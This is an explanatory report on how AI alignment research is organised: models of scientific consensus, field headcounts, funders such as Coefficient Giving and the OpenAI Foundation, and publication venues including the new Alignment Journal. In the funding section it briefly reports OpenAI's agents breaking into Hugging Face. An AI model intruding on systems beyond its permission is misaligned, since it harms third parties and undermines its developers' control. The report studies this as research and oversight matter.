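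Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know how promising each method is and can recognise a correct answer. He defended the first assumption as an idealisation, since scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are using a method. The second is harder to defend for a young field. When researchers dispute what would count as success, as they do among alignment's competing approaches, the model can't determine how many people should work on each approach.

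### Choosing between theories

If researchers in a field divide between two rival theories, some of them are certain to be working on a false one. Kitcher compared this drawback with that of having everyone work on the wrong theory.

Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, where *q*₁ is larger and *q*₁ + *q*₂ = 1. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the field gains *u*₁ if that theory is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false. If researchers divide between the theories, the field gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, if the true theory overcomes its current problems, which happens with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise. If both theories have enough people, dividing is better when *pu*₂ is greater than (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁.

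For example, if *u*₁ is 1, *u*₂ is 0.6 and *p* is 0.5, dividing is worth 0.3. If the likelier theory has a probability of 0.55, committing to it is worth only 0.1, so the field should divide. At a probability of 0.8, committing is worth 0.6, so the field should commit. It should also commit if it needs to act soon, which makes *u*₁ large compared with *u*₂, or if even a true theory is unlikely to overcome its problems in the time available.

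The model assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its problems. Kitcher admitted that this was very optimistic, because a clever defender can make a false theory look plausible for years. Phrenologists, for example, made their theory look plausible for decades.

### When everyone hears the same bad news

Researchers usually have to discover how promising an approach is, and they learn partly from their colleagues' results. Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study how communication affects this process. In his version, medical researchers know how well an old treatment works, but a new one might be slightly better or slightly worse. The simulation runs as follows:

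1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
2. Researchers whose belief is above 0.5 try the new treatment. The others use the old one, which tells them nothing about the new one.
3. Each researcher looks at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and updates their belief using Bayes' rule.
4. They choose again, and continue until everyone uses the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

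Zollman gave an example with four researchers, A to D, who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D try the new treatment, because only they put the probability above 0.5. The new treatment is better, but C and D each get a misleading result, one that has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance that both are this unlucky is 16 per cent. Each result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by two-thirds. If the researchers share everything, D's probability falls to 0.46 and the others' end up lower still, so nobody tries the new treatment again and the mistake is never found. If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have been 0.56, and D would have continued testing.

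Zollman then ran 10,000 simulations for groups of various sizes, up to about ten researchers. In the cycle, each researcher was in touch with two neighbours. The wheel had the same links, plus a central researcher who was in touch with everyone. In the complete network, all the researchers shared results with each other. The cycle was the most likely to reach the right answer and the complete network the least likely, but the complete network was much faster. He also tested every possible network of three to six people and found the same pattern.

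Sharing results made researchers more likely to all give up on the new treatment. When only one of six researchers was still trying it, a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone else's results, was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody trying it in the next round.

### Only for hard problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of parameter values. Zollman's two treatments had almost identical success rates, 50 and 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers each making 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell to less than 2 percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

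The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle always found the better treatment and the complete network did so 99.12 per cent of the time, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds while the cycle took 1,977. Limiting communication helped only when the options were very similar, the group was small and each researcher collected little data at a time. In easier cases, it only slowed the group down.

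*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports a similar result from 10,000 simulations of each network. Groups agreed on the wrong answer only in isolated cases, all of them in the complete network and on the harder problems. The random networks had the opposite problem, because they tended to break into separate pieces. If everyone in a small piece began by preferring the familiar option, they never experimented and had nobody else to learn from.

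These results make it unwise to advise scientists to talk to each other less. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that such advice would withhold data where good data is hardest to get. They suggest that some researchers should keep testing the option that looks worse, or that fields should require more data before accepting or rejecting a theory. They also discuss a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which the complete network outperforms the cycle if researchers try the option they think is inferior often enough. Sharing results is harmful only when it leads everyone to stop testing the option that looks worse.

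How often this happens in real science is uncertain. Zollman later gave stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and helped discredit the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. He had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. But some critics doubt that too much communication was to blame, or that historians could easily find better examples.

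Laboratory experiments provide some support. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) describes one in which people in a sparser network made smaller errors than people who all shared their answers. But he concludes that whether more connections are good or bad depends on the kind of problem and on other features of the group.

### Large fields and their leading papers

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked for signs of premature agreement in the Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations between them, and compared years when a subject had few new papers with years when it had many.

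In larger fields, the ranking of the most-cited papers changed much less from year to year. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers every year and calculated the correlation between each ranking and the next year's, where 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. They estimated a correlation of 0.25 for a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

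New papers also seemed to change a field's direction less often in large fields than in small ones. Chu and Evans used a measure that counts a paper as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the older work it builds on. By this measure, 49 per cent of papers were disruptive in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27 per cent in fields with 10,000 and 13 per cent in fields with 100,000.

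They attribute this to readers who can't keep up with new work and so judge it by its relation to papers they already know. Authors respond by tying their work to those papers, and unfamiliar ideas have trouble getting attention. Even experienced researchers cited the leading papers more often as their fields grew.

Agreement might also cause growth. In the supplementary information, Chu and Evans consider whether small fields explore until they find a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more people. The effect of size remained after they allowed for the passage of time, but they acknowledge they cannot rule out other explanations.

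Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. The same papers could remain the most cited because researchers have stopped looking for alternatives, or because those papers are correct and provide a useful foundation. Most new fields are also far smaller than those in which Chu and Evans found the strongest effects.

### After a star dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) gives better evidence about cause and effect because it uses a natural experiment, the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active when they died between 1975 and 2003. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

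Azoulay and colleagues took the papers each star published as senior author in the last five years of life. For each paper, they used software from the National Library of Medicine to find others on the same narrow topic, which gave them 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields in which the star was still alive. Publication trends in the two groups were alike before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the later differences.

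After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, that increase had offset the collaborators' decline. Most of the additional work came from people who had worked in other subfields, not from the star's established rivals. It rarely built on the star's papers, and much of it was influential. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of their least-cited papers did not rise.

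Few of the stars seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure on that person's own subject. Most of the newcomers went to subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Fewer came where the star's collaborators were close-knit or held positions that let them influence funding and publication.

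This is good evidence that a dominant scientist can discourage other approaches. It doesn't show that the subfield would have been better off without the star from the beginning, since the star's own discoveries may have made it worth entering. Other subjects may also have suffered when the newcomers left them. All the cases come from the life sciences, where researchers agree on the basic theory and most American laboratories depend on the same federal funder. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying the results to fields with a different structure, which would include most of the new fields in their early years.

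### Conditions for settling and for exploring

The choice is easier when tests take little work and give decisive results, because a field can try several approaches and then settle on the best one without much risk. Cryptographers did this in the competition to replace DES. When tests take a lot of work, a small field may not have enough people to give two approaches a fair trial. If the results are also noisy, the field should wait for more data before abandoning either approach.

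Exploration is most valuable when approaches are likely to fail for different reasons. With 60 researchers on A and 40 on B, the field in the earlier example has a 0.68 chance of success if the methods are independent. If B can succeed only when A does, the chance is 0.57, and the field would have done better to put everyone on A. If the methods never succeed together, as Kitcher assumed, the chance is 0.83. Ten groups with ten different techniques may therefore give a field little protection against failure if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption.

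A field that must act soon can't take 1,977 rounds to reach agreement when 20 would do, and it may gain more from applying a fairly good theory than from waiting for a better one. Even under a deadline, though, a second method improves the chance of an answer in time if the leading method already has so many people that another would hardly speed it up.

How much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether anyone can correct it. The phage group's early agreement only delayed research on dormant phages, because other laboratories were free to study different viruses. In Zollman's model, by contrast, nobody tests a treatment again once everyone has abandoned it. The more harm a wrong consensus would do, the more progress a field should be willing to give up to keep a few capable people on the alternative. The loss can be small. In the example with 100 researchers, moving ten of them to the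 weaker method reduces the stronger one's chance of success by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

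## Who employs and pays alignment researchers?

Researchers can keep working on an unpopular approach only if someone will pay them. In alignment research, the money usually comes from an AI company, a government institute or one of a few large donors. Nobody seems to have counted alignment researchers separately from other AI safety researchers.

### How many people work on AI safety?

The most detailed headcount, from September 2025, estimates that AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. An earlier count by the same person gave about 400 for 2022. Nobody seems to have published an update for 2026.

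Readers soon found gaps in the count. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded, objected that it omitted many Chinese groups and that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The count also listed 10 people at the Berkeley centre, where the researcher estimated there were about 18. Other entries were too high. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice, with 10 people and then with 40. A Cambridge centre appears with 25, though someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most powerful AI systems.

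The omissions are probably larger than the double counting. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation that runs AI safety courses, now work full-time in the field. Either these former students make up most of the field, or the field is much larger than 1,100 people, or 80,000 Hours uses a broader definition of a safety job than the 1,100 estimate does.

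Even the technical total covers more than alignment, because about 100 of the 600 worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and Apollo Research, which mainly test models.

### Companies, non-profits and universities

About a fifth of the technical staff in the 2025 count belonged to university groups, many of them a professor with a few students. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together had about 90 people, or 15 per cent, but outsiders can only guess how many of a company's engineers work on safety. Most of the others were at non-profits and small companies. Governments have become significant employers too. The count gave UK AISI 50 technical staff, and its *The Alignment Project* now reports that the institute has recruited over 100.

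A July 2026 analysis of three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, found about 2,300 safety papers since 2019 and checked them for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. MATS, a fellowship programme, led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's count includes some papers that its members only co-authored or mentored. Company researchers co-authored many more papers than they led. Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51.

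Most of the recent growth has come from outside these organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 16 per cent did (150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available). Nine papers are too few to prove much, but the share was also higher across 2019 to 2025, at roughly a third of all papers. The analysis missed perhaps a tenth of the links, and it did not trace who paid for the papers without one. Their authors presumably had ordinary university posts, public grants or jobs at unlisted companies.

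### Fellowships instead of departments

Many people enter the field through a fellowship, which typically lasts a few months and gives them a mentor and a research project. MATS, one of the best known, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. It reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety.

The fellowships now produce beginners faster than the field can easily employ them. 80,000 Hours quotes an estimate that about 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, nearly twice the workforce in the 2025 count. Some will complete more than one, and others will take jobs elsewhere in machine learning. But organisations are short of experienced researchers to supervise the rest, so they prefer beginners who can already work alone. Organisations also struggle to fill non-research posts, for which only about 300 people will complete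 fellowships in 2026. When the policy institute IAPS advertised a three-month fellowship, thousands of people applied, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

80,000 Hours gives recruitment programmes much of the credit for the field's growth from a few dozen people in 2017. Its best evidence is a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60 per cent of whom named a particular programme as one of the most important influences on their choice of career. The survey left out everyone who took a course and then did something else, much as histories of successful fields leave out the fields that failed. Coefficient Giving also pays for many of the programmes.

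Degrees in the subject are only beginning to appear. The University of Florida's *Education* page describes plans for a two-year master's in AI safety, which the university calls the first interdisciplinary one. Students would take three courses for each of three certificates (technology and society, safe AI, and AI governance), then do a project with an industrial partner. Only the safe AI certificate deals directly with how to build safe systems.

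No university seems to have a department of alignment. The 2025 count lists research groups and centres but no departments. A doctoral student in alignment therefore usually takes a degree in computer science or a neighbouring subject, and other departments control hiring, as in most of cognitive science. Centres are also easier to close than departments. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shut in 2024 after nineteen years.

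Companies and non-profits provide alignment researchers with something like the internal labour market that university departments provide in other fields. MATS fellows go to work at Redwood Research or Anthropic, and some later mentor new fellows. But non-profits have to ask their donors for more money every year or two, while universities pay their professors mostly from tuition and public money.

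### Coefficient Giving

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In the conference analysis, 120 papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy and 10 acknowledged the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Those 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of the total, so the donor accounts for much more of the field's philanthropy than of its research. Its real share of the research is probably somewhat higher, because it also pays the general running costs of organisations whose papers may not mention it.

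Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These commitments may take years to pay out. For example, the 2026 total includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Redwood's grant of more than $70 million covers two years.

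Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman waited twelve days for $10 million to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

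Warren Weaver also relied on his staff's judgement of people, and speed is valuable to donors who expect very powerful AI within a few years. But this approach gives a few people a lot of influence. Only a few dozen people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety, and Coefficient says that staff time limits it more than anything else. If these grantmakers share a mistaken view of which approaches are promising, researchers who disagree with them have few other places to apply. Coefficient's staff at least know the history of earlier patrons. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the two grantmakers who recommended the Epoch grant, wrote the case studies of law and economics and bioethics.

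### The other donors

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, estimated in mid-2026 what each donor gave to AI safety in 2025 and would give in 2026. These are the six largest, in millions of dollars:

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
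| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

Many of the figures in the table are guesses. The 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, probably because the two cover different sets of grants. If the table is roughly right, Coefficient's share of the six funders' total will fall from about 75 per cent to 57 per cent in one year.

Much of that improvement is uncertain. The expected figure for Longview is double the increase shown on its website for the first half of 2026. The list of donors also makes funding look more varied than it is. Longview mostly advises other wealthy people on where to give. Lightcone Commons, a smaller fund that opened in 2026, got its first funding from Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn, who already funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

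Some organisations have still avoided depending on a single funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit. FAR.AI would probably survive losing any one of them, though it might have to shrink.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could eventually outspend all of these donors. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its stake in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. Hardly any of this was cash, and the foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million.

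The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, but almost none of that can have gone to alignment. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) shows that $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations.

The pledges are far larger. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year in medical research, employment, community programmes and "AI resilience", and repeated an earlier promise of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. Model safety is one of the four parts of AI resilience that Zaremba listed in *Resilience in the age of AI*, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across all four.

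The bulletin counted the $130 million as already granted in its estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026. The four areas share the $130 million, so the amount for model safety must be smaller, and the amount for alignment smaller still. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. That total covers all its programmes, including medicine, so it is still unclear how much has reached alignment researchers.

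### The Alignment Project

UK AISI set up the Alignment Project, a fund with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to write full proposals, helped them improve their plans, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the results. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants. By then new partners had brought total support to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

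About one application in thirteen succeeded. The selection process was slower than Coefficient's, since applications had closed five months earlier, but it drew on more people's judgement.

Many of the winners came from other subjects. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. They will apply the same methods to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should remember or forget about its users. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. The Rockefeller Foundation attracted physicists to biology in much the same way.

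Public bodies contribute to the fund, including UK Research and Innovation, which pays for much of Britain's academic science, and ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research. AISI gives a separate figure only for OpenAI, so the public bodies' contributions are hard to determine. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research institute, did announce up to $1 million from Canada's AI safety institute, reserved for Canadian research. Some of the support is computing time, including up to £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services.

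The fund may not last. The government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and AISI said it would open in the summer. According to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. An economist with a grant of one or two years may finish a first alignment project and have nowhere to apply for funding for a second.

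### Companies that pay for research on their own products

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, for research that might find fault with OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the money does not influence how AISI selects projects and only allows it to fund more of those it has already vetted.

The timing supports this, because experts had reviewed the proposals before OpenAI joined. Anthropic and Amazon had backed the fund from the start, before anyone applied, so for them the argument depends on AISI's reviewers being independent. Nothing AISI has published about the process suggests that either company chose projects.

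A company can still influence the research it funds without choosing the projects. Researchers applying in later rounds will know who the donors are, and a fund that hopes companies will give again has a reason not to offend those companies. Applicants might avoid proposing, for example, to investigate whether a company should delay its next model. The economics course for American judges suited its corporate donors even though some lecturers were liberals.

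There is also a good case for taking the money. OpenAI argues that companies have no advantage in many kinds of exploratory research, and that outside teams should develop ideas that would still matter if today's main methods fail. Philip Kitcher gave a similar reason for keeping some chemists on the less promising method. The 60 projects would have had about a fifth less support without OpenAI. A government fund that pools money from several donors also gives each donor less control than a direct grant would.

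Companies also control access to their most advanced models, which money can't replace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

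Researchers who need a company's permission to investigate it are freer to criticize it if they don't also need its money. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood's funding came from Coefficient. Redwood could therefore publish a finding that embarrassed OpenAI without losing its main source of income, though it might not be invited back.

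### Is the field self-sustaining?

Snodin and Kinniment's definition requires many research groups, a clear identity and diverse funding. AI safety easily has enough groups. The 2025 count includes nearly 70 active technical organisations, and 466 institutions applied to the Alignment Project, so many more would probably do the work if someone paid for it. The field's identity is less clear, since researchers disagree about what "alignment" means, and many people who have recently written safety papers have no visible connection to the organisations that built the field.

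Funding is the weakest of the three, but some parts of the field are much more exposed than others. If Coefficient stopped giving, the companies' own teams would carry on, because a company can't sell a model that ignores its customers' instructions. Most of the academics who published safety papers in 2026 would probably carry on too. The non-profits would suffer most. They could ask AI companies for money instead, but then they would be working for the companies they are supposed to examine. AI safety as a whole may therefore be close to self-sustaining, but independent alignment research is not.

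Governments and industry took over funding molecular biology from the Rockefeller Foundation, but Coefficient is preparing its grantees for new philanthropists to take over from it. Stan reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects people who have grown rich from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Only part of this would go to AI safety, and Berger calls the figure a projection.

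Such money would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, but Stan argues that it would also tie independent scrutiny of AI companies to the value of those companies' shares. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem, since nearly all its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. A field with ten donors is usually safer than one with a single donor, because ten donors are unlikely to run short of money in the same year. But if most of them hold shares in the same two companies, one fall in the market could force those donors to cut their grants together.

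## Where is alignment research published, and who judges it?

Donors who give millions of dollars to alignment research usually can't check the results themselves. In older sciences they could rely on journal referees, but alignment researchers publish in many places, and much of their work never goes through peer review.

### Forums, preprints, companies and conferences

Web forums are the quickest way to get comments. The best known is LessWrong, which also hosts posts on many other subjects. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, is more selective. Transformer reports that members must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment for a living is not enough. Membership is therefore some evidence of an author's standing, but little evidence that a particular result is right. Readers discuss some posts carefully, but nobody is obliged to do so.

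Researchers also post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Readers may find mistakes in a famous preprint within days but never check an obscure one. By the time a conference meets, most people in the field have usually seen its big papers on social media.

Companies review their employees' papers for more than accuracy before releasing them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed drafts, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. A former researcher there said it was much easier to make claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but any company has a similar reason to be careful about publishing bad news.

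Machine learning conferences send papers to referees, who are unpaid and busy. So many referees had ChatGPT do their reviews that ICML, one of the largest conferences, condemned the practice. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compared to three years in other fields. Traditional journals are slower, and their referees may not know the alignment literature.

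David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at these conferences. Some said they were too busy or didn't know how to write such papers. Others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. That last reason is the most worrying, because close colleagues are likely to share a researcher's assumptions.

### A hundredfold rise in conference papers

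The July 2026 analysis of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which also counted affiliations and funders, is the best evidence of how much safety research passes peer review. It used a language model to assign each of the 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019 to one of four classes, based on title and abstract: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2 per cent) as safety research and sorted them into 17 topics.

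| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold, but the conferences also grew, so the 25-fold rise in their share is a better measure.

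The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Training methods for alignment had 457. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it should reason, had 27. AI control, the search for ways to use a system safely even if it is misaligned, had 9.

The numbers are small partly because the analysis covers only papers accepted for the main conferences, and a lot of safety research appears in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. An approach with nine conference papers may have many more elsewhere. The model also did not score papers on their relevance to the most serious risks, so the count includes papers that have little to do with those risks.

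Classifying papers by their abstracts can also mislead, because authors can describe the same experiment as safety research or as, say, research on false statements by chatbots. The safety share almost tripled between 2023 and 2024. Some of that rise must come from new research, but some may come from authors adopting a fashionable word, as chemists did with "nanotechnology". The classifier's reasoning for every paper is public, so someone could check a sample against the full texts.

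### Safetywashing

A more serious kind of relabelling is "safetywashing", in which someone presents a gain in general capability as progress on safety. Suppose a safety test asks medical questions and counts wrong answers as dangerous. A larger model will probably do better because it knows more medicine. If the test ranks models in the same order as a test of general knowledge, a company can move up the safety ranking without doing any safety research.

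In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability.

Such a gain can still protect people, since a patient benefits from correct advice whatever the reason for it. But a donor who funds it as safety research is paying for work the company would have done anyway.

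Later work suggests the relationship is less simple. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agree, but for bias, safety detection, and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings for the same concept is often near zero or negative. A company could therefore choose the benchmark on which its model looks best. The disagreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because "bias" may cover several different things.

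More capable models can also be less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and finds preliminary evidence in several of them that stronger models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) says an evaluator may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 was too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

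Safety scores can rise or fall with capability, so a researcher who claims to have made a model safer should also report how its capability changed. Gains that capability can't explain are the most convincing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives an encouraging example, in which training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from general improvements alone.

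### The Alignment Journal

In 2026, the physicist Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national information technology laboratory, announced the Alignment Journal. According to its first announcement, the journal would give priority to work that needs more rigorous checking than a blog post gets but is unlikely to do well at a machine learning conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a benchmark score.

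Riedel and MacKinlay think the main shortage is of referees' attention, so they intend to pay for it. The plans that the Alignment Journal published suggest $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scheme would work as follows:

- **Base pay:** $100, plus $20 for each page.
- **Quality:** double the base pay for an excellent review.
- **Speed:** $100 for each week before a four-week deadline.
- **Reviewer abstract:** $300 for writing a public summary of the paper.

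A reviewer who finishes an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600. An excellent review finished two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper, and they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

The reviewer abstract is probably the more useful of the two ideas. In it, a referee explains the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who should read it, whereas readers learn from a journal's acceptance only that the paper passed. Authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper. The founders tried both ideas on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, at about $850 per paper, and found little conflict between authors and referees. Referees sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies.

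Paying referees may cause problems. Editors could favour their friends, referees could dispute the editors' opinion of their work, and many government employees can't take the money. Outsiders may also see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket donations. The founders say they will change or drop the scheme if it works badly.

### Who gets in

To be accepted by the Alignment Journal, a paper must be correct, add to people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors also want claims that would still matter without "any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" could qualify. They particularly want negative results, such as proofs that something is impossible.

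This rule is sensible for a field in which a study of one chatbot may be out of date within a year. Goldwasser and Micali's definition of security, by contrast, has been useful to cryptographers for decades. But a theorem can also last because it has little to do with any real system. The editors do accept rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models and experiments that test a theoretical claim.

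The rule suits theorists best, including the few who get agent foundations papers into conferences. It also suits mathematicians, economists and physicists who are new to the subject and need a publication that their own departments will recognise. Most empirical researchers will have to publish elsewhere. Editors will usually reject without review benchmark papers, capability tests that offer no theoretical advance, and interpretability papers that describe findings in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would probably reject much of the work that conferences now accept as safety research.

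That is fairer than it sounds, because those researchers can already publish at the conferences. But the journal is also unlikely, for now, to review work on human–AI interaction, security engineering, or the ethics and governance of AI. Readers who take the journal's name literally may conclude that these subjects have nothing to do with alignment.

The journal began with eight senior editors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Vanessa Kosoy, who looks for mathematical guarantees that an agent is safe. Its seven advisers include Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Tsimerman, who now also works on safety at OpenAI. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave money, and NTT Research gave in-kind support.

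Authors must post a preprint under their names, so referees can easily find out whose work they are judging. In a small field, they may know the author well. The journal tries to widen the pool of referees by announcing the papers under review and letting any researcher volunteer. At first it accepted papers only by invitation, but it planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

### A community that checks its own work

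*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, questioned how alignment researchers judge one another's work. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the field's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might join a club, read the forums, take a job at an AI company and then write papers for the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues called the resulting group an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

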